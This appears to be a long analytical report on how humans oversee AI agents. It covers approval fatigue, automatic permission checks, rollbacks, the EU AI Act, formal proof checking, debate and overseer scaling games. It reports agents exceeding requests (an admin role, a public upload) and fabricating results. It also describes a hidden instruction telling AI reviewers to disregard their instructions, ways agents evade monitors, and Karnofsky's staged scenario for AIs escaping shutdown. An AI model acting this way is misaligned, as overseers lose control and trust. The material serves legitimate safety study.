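| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Even an engineer who never slept would read less than half of the agents' text in a week. Much of it is routine and nobody needs to read it, but checking a difficult passage takes longer than reading it.

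Agents' requests also compete for their supervisors' attention. One Anthropic engineer compared agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box with the same alarm as if they had cut a finger. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in employees' sessions waiting for a person. Without those waits, the sessions would have taken about a fifth of the time, which gives a company a strong reason to have agents ask people less often.

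Anthropic's staff have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. The share of their sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the report, explains that an automatic classifier judged 2,000 one-line descriptions of sessions. It counted planning and reviewing other agents' work, but also writing reusable instructions and building dashboards, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' work people check. Since these are sessions with Claude, an AI system also does part of the managing.

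### How supervising agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that Bainbridge's ironies apply to AI agents, and that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Someone using an agent has to do their own job and also judge whether each step is safe. To judge a step properly, they have to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. Because most steps are harmless, people start approving them quickly out of habit, and don't easily return to careful thought when a dangerous step arrives. They also tend to defer to the machine, especially if they see its answer before forming their own.

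Dhanorkar and colleagues, whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that even experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

These shortcuts are risky because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. In research on "agentic upward deception", agents that met an obstacle sometimes hid their failure by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results, much as the agent in AISI's test disguised its earlier activity. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary cannot notice this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with the raw record of the agent's actions, which a computer can partly do.

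The evidence that people lose skills is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that may only show that they were doing less of the work at the time. A closer parallel comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using an AI detection tool, and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop, but it measured the skill doctors would need if the tool failed.

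Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make later agents harder to review. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for writing that way, and the next reviewers will find even less to question. Mitchell and colleagues predict this effect but have not observed it in a working product, though it fits earlier findings that people prefer chatbots that flatter them.

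Their remedies fall into two groups. Some change what the reviewer sees and does:

- reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's;
- the agent presents related changes together, instead of asking about each one;
- software checks whatever needs no judgement, so that people can concentrate on the rest.

Other measures change how an employer organises the work. Employers can require reviewers to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the job without AI, and can bar anyone from approving work that benefits them. They can also plant known errors among the agent's actions to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Planted errors are especially useful because tired reviewers may not realise they are tired.

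These measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long each reviewer takes is a form of workplace surveillance, and early studies suggest that people dislike systems that force them to think. Mitchell and colleagues also have not tested the whole package on people supervising agents. They reject the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives its user a page to judge, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise an action. The distinction is fair, but we can only find out how well people adapt by measuring it.

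### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, published the largest such measurement in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, would no longer ask most users to approve each action. Instead, an automatic check would allow safe actions and block risky ones.

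A research firm paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request for permission with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session to about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

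The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers caught six, so requiring human approval as well would still have let 110 through. Human approval was a very weak safeguard in this experiment, though how far people can trust an AI system as a reviewer is a separate question.

The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, and might have been more careful with their own company's database. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those where people approved actions manually and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour,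 but points out that the automatic check still misses 11 per cent. He worries less about accidents than about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests. Nearly all the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Their settings are better evidence, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about system commands.

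Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they have not stopped paying attention altogether. They see far fewer plans than permission requests, and they know what they wanted the agent to do. But they may be rejecting plans because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

Automatic checking also recreates Bainbridge's problem, because people get the hardest cases after losing most of their practice on easy ones. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

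### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that people interrupt rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than a loss of attention, since people who had stopped watching would interrupt less.

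People interrupt agents for more modest reasons than "active monitoring" suggests. In 32 per cent of cases they supplied missing information or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm is not among the five most common reasons. The interruptions show that people are steering their agents, but we can learn little from them about how many dangerous actions people would stop.

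Timing limits this method too. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user has to notice and react quickly. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and many users will have gone to do something else by the end. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

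Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, also uses an automatic reviewer. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and the agent can often find a safer alternative by itself. Users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations. Companies can therefore ask people far fewer questions, but this is an improvement only if the reviewer picks the right ones.

### Stop buttons and rollbacks

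A person who can't review every action may still hope to stop the agent or undo what it did, but stopping it requires knowing when to press the switch, which is the problem Wiener raised. With an automatic stop, engineers have to make that decision in advance by specifying a condition, such as "more than 100 deleted files in a minute". This condition would catch a runaway deletion, but it would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up and miss an agent that deletes one essential file.

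Some errors have no such signature. An Anthropic employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account. Administrators assign such roles legitimately, so the action was wrong only because it went beyond the request. The automatic check caught it by comparing the action with the request. An engineer could have banned the role, but could not have written a rule for every way an action might exceed a request.

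Stopping also has to leave things in a safe condition. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, an immediate stop may leave half of them in each. Before the agent starts, the operator should work out how to finish or reverse an interrupted move.

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, so it requires a saved copy from before the fault. Version-control software can restore any version a programmer has saved, but not unsaved changes. Claude Code's automatic check now looks for unsaved work before allowing a command that would discard it. A rollback can also fail if the fault is found too late. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers that an agent has been corrupting its accounts for 40, every remaining backup contains errors. Even with a clean copy, the company loses the good work done since, unless it can separate that work from the errors.

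Restoring a computer can't recall an email that a customer has already read. But Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible, so rollbacks could help with most individual errors. Claude classified each action separately, however, so the estimate can miss harm from a series of steps that are each reversible.

### What European law asks of human overseers

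Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
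- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers most weaknesses Bainbridge identified, but it is much less specific about whether a person can do all this at the speed and volume of an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues make this criticism of oversight rules in general. Knowing about automation bias is a modest defence against it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors overseers must catch. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and still have reviewers who miss most dangerous commands, though a regulator might then argue that its oversight was not "effective".

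*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems designed to work largely without people. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the strict duties apply only to high-risk ones, such as systems used in education or the courts and safety components of certain products. An agent that writes ordinary business software may not be covered by those duties.

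None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Do people need to read everything?

People might supervise agents by checking a random sample of their work, as auditors do with invoices and factory inspectors do with bolts. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A reviewer examines 200 chosen at random, which takes most of a working day at two minutes each. The chance that the sample includes the harmful action is 200/10,000, or 2 per cent.

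The reviewer also has to recognise a harmful action when they see it. If they do so with probability q, and there are k harmful actions that day, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − 0.02q)^k. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who does no better than Anthropic's testers.

| Harmful actions per day | Perfect reviewer (q = 1) | Reviewer who recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
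| 1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 24% |

With one harmful action a day, the perfect reviewer would need about five months to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one, and the other reviewer would need about three years. Someone who examines a sample without interruptions should do better than a tester clicking through requests, so a real reviewer's results would probably fall between the two columns.

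Sampling therefore reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. Finding one instance of a fault can still be very useful, because engineers can then search the records of all the other copies for it. But that search comes too late to prevent an irreversible action a copy has already taken, and a single such action may cause serious harm.

The largest users of agents would struggle to have people review even 2 per cent of their agents' decisions. In September Anthropic released figures on the supervision of its own agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Yang, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, about 30,000 agents were working for the company at once in August, and it analysed over a billion of their decisions from that month. A 2 per cent sample would be 20 million decisions. If each reviewer handled 200 a day for 20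 working days, Anthropic would need 5,000 reviewers, and it has a little over 3,500 employees. Its automatic monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month, which a small team could review. But this count doesn't show how many dangerous decisions the monitors allowed.

People could instead review only high-stakes actions. If 0.8 per cent of those billion decisions were irreversible, the share Anthropic estimates for its customers, there would be 8 million a month, enough work for 2,000 reviewers. The company would have to narrow the category much further, for example to payments above a certain size or changes to live systems.

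Someone also has to recognise that an action is dangerous before it happens. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. Agents upload files routinely, and only the destination made this upload dangerous. A fixed list of actions that need review works well for those that are always serious, such as deleting a database. For other actions, people rely on an automatic check to select what they review, so they will never see a dangerous action that the check classes as routine.

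Reviewing results instead of steps saves the most reading. It works very well where the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. For software, the evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote for employees with code that the same employees wrote themselves, in the same month and the same part of the company's software. Park reports that they found no difference in how often somebody later deleted or reversed the code. But a security weakness that nobody noticed would not appear in these figures.

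A good result can also hide a bad method. If Claude had obtained full administrative control to read the billing records, the employee would have received the right records and had no reason to look further. Reviewing results is safest when the agent couldn't have done lasting harm, for instance because it worked on a separate copy without access to passwords or the internet. At Adobe, an agent builds and checks web pages, and engineers then review the finished changes. They don't have to review the intermediate steps, but the number of finished changes is also growing. Anthropic found that business customers who switched to automatic approval produced about 25 per cent more finished changes.

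## Can a weaker overseer check a stronger machine?

Reviewing results instead of steps works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. To find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, a person with pencil and paper has to try one division after another. But if someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer. The checker doesn't need to be good at factoring or to trust whoever suggested the numbers, so a slow and limited overseer can accept such answers from a far more capable machine.

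Other answers are about as hard to check as to find. A weaker player can see at once that a chess program's recommended move is legal, but to confirm that no other move is better, they would have to analyse the game about as deeply as the program did. Advice on where to build a factory is more like the chess move than the factoring problem. How well people can oversee a stronger machine therefore depends on how much of its work they can turn into answers that can be checked easily and reliably. They have gone furthest with this in mathematics.

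### Proofs too long to read

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check all of it, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Mathematicians most often use software called Lean for this. Every proof in Lean has to pass a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed rules to each step. The kernel has no mathematical insight and can only accept or reject a proof. These two responses are enough to satisfy Ashby's law of requisite variety, because every faulty proof calls for the same response, rejection.

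Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and is about 500,000 lines long. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines, or about 14 per second. Someone reading one line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would need almost nine years to read them all.

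Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising the same theorem by a different route, tried to check the result on his own computer, but it ran out of memory. He ran the check after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the theorem was the last on a list of 100 that people had used for 20 years to measure progress in formal mathematics. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, even if they can't follow the proof.

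Checking can also be fast. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one new checker goes through Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The library holds 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a Cornell mathematician, suspects that people will find more errors.

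None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checked manuscripts are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that the kernel would have rejected the flawed one at the first step that the wrong sign made invalid.

### What a certificate leaves open

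Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If its author writes contradictory conditions, no number can satisfy them, and Lean will accept a very short proof that covers no cases.

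The code may also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. Anyone who accepted the main proof because the paper came with Lean code would have been relying on an unchecked argument.

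Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which are part of more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false. Still, people could read 5,600 lines, unlike the millions of lines in the largest proofs.

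Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written version may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can grow without limit when an outside force acts on the fluid. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may change the argument. They also show that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, though an expert can still compare a particular text with its translation.

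Outside mathematics, the hardest part is usually writing the statement to be proved. An engineer can state formally that a program never changes files outside its own folder and then ask an AI system for a proof, but nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that a marketing plan is honest or that a new drug is worth its side effects. Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose we put into a machine applies equally to the statements we ask it to prove.

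### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but it passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker because each had a different bug. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the independent checker's bug had been fixed a week earlier, and that Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of the report.

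De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, since the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof system, is more doubtful. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he compares the arrangement to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Both points are fair, since the second checker failed when it mattered most, but an up-to-date copy would have caught the false proof.

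Lean's developers have since added a stronger safeguard. Claude, closely supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, wrote a new checker and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's main kernel checked that proof, but the new checker still adds protection, because a false theorem can now get through only if the kernel wrongly approved the proof and the new checker also accepts the theorem. Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language, to guard against faults in the software that runs it.

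Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used the new checker to test it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But such bugs are more dangerous when a machine that is very good at finding them writes the proof, so the overseer's tools have to improve along with the machine they check.

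### Debate before a weaker judge

Most of what an AI agent does can't be stated formally for a kernel to check, but its overseer can question it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. But a person with only one adviser gets only the information that adviser provides, which is a serious weakness if the adviser is trying to mislead them.

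In a debate, a second AI system tries to expose the first one's errors, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and gave a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation and reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions have short proofs. If the same judge watches a perfectly played debate, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

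A debate between two AI systems can let a weaker judge answer a question it couldn't work out alone. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a given chess position within 20 moves, counting both players' moves. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible games, far too many to examine. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win, White always has a move that preserves it, and if not, Black always has a reply that prevents it. So if both systems find those moves, the judge can answer the question from the result of a single game.

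The theorem depends on conditions that real debates may not meet. Both debaters must play perfectly, since a mistake can make the debater arguing for the truth lose. They must compete, because two systems that agree to deceive the judge will succeed. The judge must also correctly answer the small question that the debate ends on. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but a debate about economic policy may come down to a question on which human judges are biased.

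The 2018 theorem also allows the honest debater unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras devised a version in which the honest side only has to do the original work, even if its opponent can compute exponentially more. Suppose the two sides disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. The judge asks each for its result at the halfway point. If these differ, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Repeating this about 20 times leaves a single step, which the judge checks.

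Debate works when the honest side knows the right result at every step, but it may fail if the opponent builds a misleading argument. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into 1,000 plausible parts, one of them wrong, so that neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but has only one chance in 1,000 of pointing to the flawed part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution, in which one side divides up the claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. An honest debater can then win without finding the flaw, as long as the honest argument does not depend on very small differences in those estimates.

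Experiments have given debate some support. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, and 74 per cent after talking to one adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker AI judges answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 48. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people's accuracy in judging COVID-19 claims was about ten percentage points higher after a debate than after talking to one AI adviser.

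The judges in the reading experiments were at a disadvantage mainly because they had not seen the text, which debaters could quote to them. A superintelligent debater would know things its judge could not understand even with the text in front of them. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser across the tasks, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate often did little better than letting the judge answer alone.

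### Rating overseers against the systems they watch

These experiments measure whether oversight helps at one level of ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of success changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the system trying to escape it, and scored both with the Elo system that chess players use. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the weaker player's expected score is

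1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player's expected score against an equally rated opponent is 50 per cent. It falls to 24 per cent if the player is rated 200 points lower, and to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, if the gap is 400 points. At 800 points it is 1 per cent.

Engels and colleagues gave each AI model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on its results against the other models. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected that in each game, a model would be unable to play below some level of general ability, improve steadily above it, and stop improving past a second, higher level.

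The last stage shows how a weaker player can become safe from a stronger one. In a counting game, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16 wins against any opponent, however intelligent. The researchers had models write programs to play this game, and the programs stopped improving once they reached the perfect strategy.

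They then studied four games meant to resemble real oversight:

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds a hidden fault in a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
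| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is the highest figure only because a judge can be right half of the time by guessing. The other three figures are close to the 9 per cent that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap, but they do not follow directly from it, because the 400 points are a gap in general ability and the gap in a particular game may be larger or smaller. The figures are projections from fitted lines and assume the best arrangement of overseers that the researchers could find.

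In three of the four games, the overseer gained more from greater ability than the system it watched. In debates and wargames, stronger systems did hardly any better against the overseer than weaker ones. This undermines the idea that intelligence always favours deception over detection, and it gives people a reason to improve their overseers. In the fourth game, Backdoor Code, the watched system gained more because stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

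The low success rates are harder to apply outside the games. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, the wargame was role-play with a third model as referee, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are also weak evidence of how the agents of late 2026 would perform.

### Passing trust up a chain

If the gap in ability is too large for one overseer, people might use several. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues worked out when this helps. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

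If the overseer and the system it oversees gain equally from greater ability, and each has an even chance of winning when they are equally able, then an overseer has a 9 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance to about 6 per cent, because each step has a 24 per cent chance of success and both must succeed.

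Suppose the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If the opponent is 800 points ahead in general ability, the overseer is still 400 points behind on the task and has a 9 per cent chance of succeeding in one step. If people divide the gap into four steps of 200 points, each overseer starts 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. More steps would lower that figure again. A chain can therefore help a great deal when the overseer's job is easier than its opponent's, but 33 per cent is a very poor chance if failure means losing control for good.

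The calculation also assumes that a win makes the next model trustworthy. If an inspector finds a fault in a program, that shows its author is dangerous, which is useful, but finding nothing doesn't show that the author will inspect others' programs honestly. Before people promote a model to overseer, they need evidence about how it will behave in a job it has not yet done.

Companies would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation. If the chance of a permanent failure is p each time, the chance that humans are still in control after k generations is (1 − p)^k. With a new generation every month, that chance falls to half in under six years if p is 1 per cent, and in less than seven months if p is 10 per cent. Slower releases would lengthen both periods even if oversight did not improve.

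### Who checks the overseers?

AI overseers are attractive because, unlike people, they can read as fast as other AI systems write. Claude Code's automatic check already does this job for programmers. But an overseer trained in much the same way as the system it watches may have the same faults, just as copies of one model do. If people add a third system to watch the second, they must then ask whether they can trust the third. Each added layer reduces the problem only if its mistakes differ from those of the layer below.

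More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries discussed this problem when they met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They said a central gap is that nobody has verified whether the AI systems that do the overseeing are aligned. The gap is widening because developers now use AI for much of their internal research, including safety tests and oversight. As a result, they may no longer understand how their own safeguards work, even if each one performs well.

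An overseer also has to read what the other system produces, and that text may contain instructions aimed at the overseer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with a message hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The message told any AI reviewer to disregard its other instructions and judge the paper favourably. A human author presumably put it there, and the publisher has retracted the paper. A capable agent could try the same thing on its monitor, perhaps in a form that no person would recognise as a message. Such a message wouldn't work on a proof kernel, which doesn't interpret the text it checks.

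Oversight can have weak points that don't involve the overseer's judgement. In a test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, published in October 2026, METR found several ways an agent could avoid being watched.

People can test an AI overseer with planted harmful actions, much as they can test human reviewers. This measures honest mistakes quite well, but it reveals deliberate leniency only if the overseer can't tell the planted actions from real ones. The Singapore meeting warned that models can now often recognise tests. A deliberately lenient overseer that recognised the tests could catch every planted action and still let a real one pass. Testers could reduce this risk by copying the planted actions from real incidents and mixing them into ordinary work.

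Another proposal from the same meeting is to use overseers that are not agents. Such a system would have no tools or task of its own and would only estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule. A simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Without a goal, the overseer would have less reason to side with the agent it checks, though its estimates could still be wrong in the same cases as the agent's. Someone also has to write the safety rule, so the difficulty of stating formally what people want remains.

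The participants also cautioned that better oversight does not automatically make AI safer. If companies use it to build systems more capable than people can monitor, they could widen the gap and depend entirely on AI overseers to manage it. That objection is about how companies use the methods, and it is weaker where the chain of overseers ends in something people can check themselves. For example, an AI system wrote Lean's new checker, but mathematicians don't have to trust that system because they can run the proof of the checker's correctness through a kernel that people wrote. Nobody has a comparable check for an overseer that judges whether an agent's business decisions are honest.

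## Would a faster and more capable AI win a contest with humans?

Even if an AI system's goals conflict with people's and it acts on them, which is the premise Samuel found missing, the argument from capability asymmetry still depends on the faster and more intelligent side winning. To win, an AI system would have to use its speed and intelligence to gain money, machines, weapons or human cooperation. People who agree that a conflict is possible disagree about how easily it could do so.

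Writers also mean different things by winning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to overcome all opposition and control the world. The lead required depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be harder than wrecking civilisation, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks, whereas an AI system could wreck civilisation even if it destroyed itself in the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone predicting human extinction must also explain why nobody would survive and adapt, given that people live in scattered places and varied conditions.

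### A lead that rivals cannot close

Bostrom's case depends on how fast an AI improves. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to improve itself. The rival will stay close behind if the AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, but if that takes a week, the rival will still be six months behind when the leader's system has abilities nobody can match. Bostrom expected these to include hacking, persuasion, long-range planning, making money and inventing weapons, and a system could use any of them to get the others.

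MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. It cites the board game Go, where within about a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of Go and was far better than any human after three days. Chess programs, by contrast, played at the level of ordinary club players for decades before they beat the world champion. If general AI improves as gradually as chess programs did, people will have years to study systems of roughly human ability and use them to prepare for stronger ones.

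The United States arguably held such a lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain people in such a position would not restrain an AI. Most people, for instance, would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would help. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would accept that bet at slightly better odds.

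The American example is weaker than it looks, though, because the United States had few bombs in the first years and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and over 20 million people. Perhaps the Americans lacked a decisive advantage as well as the will to use one.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines the first AI that can do any job a person can do from a computer. He uses Cotra's estimates that training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy would need about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies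 for a year.

That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Humans could respond by switching off the servers, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make life harder for the AIs. But he expects them to get round it in stages:

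1. They behave well while companies put them to work throughout the economy.
2. They acquire servers that are safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting people to rent property for them, or by making it look as if a company's own servers are still doing the company's work.
3. From there they earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons.
4. They become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

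Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions have them too, and that people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

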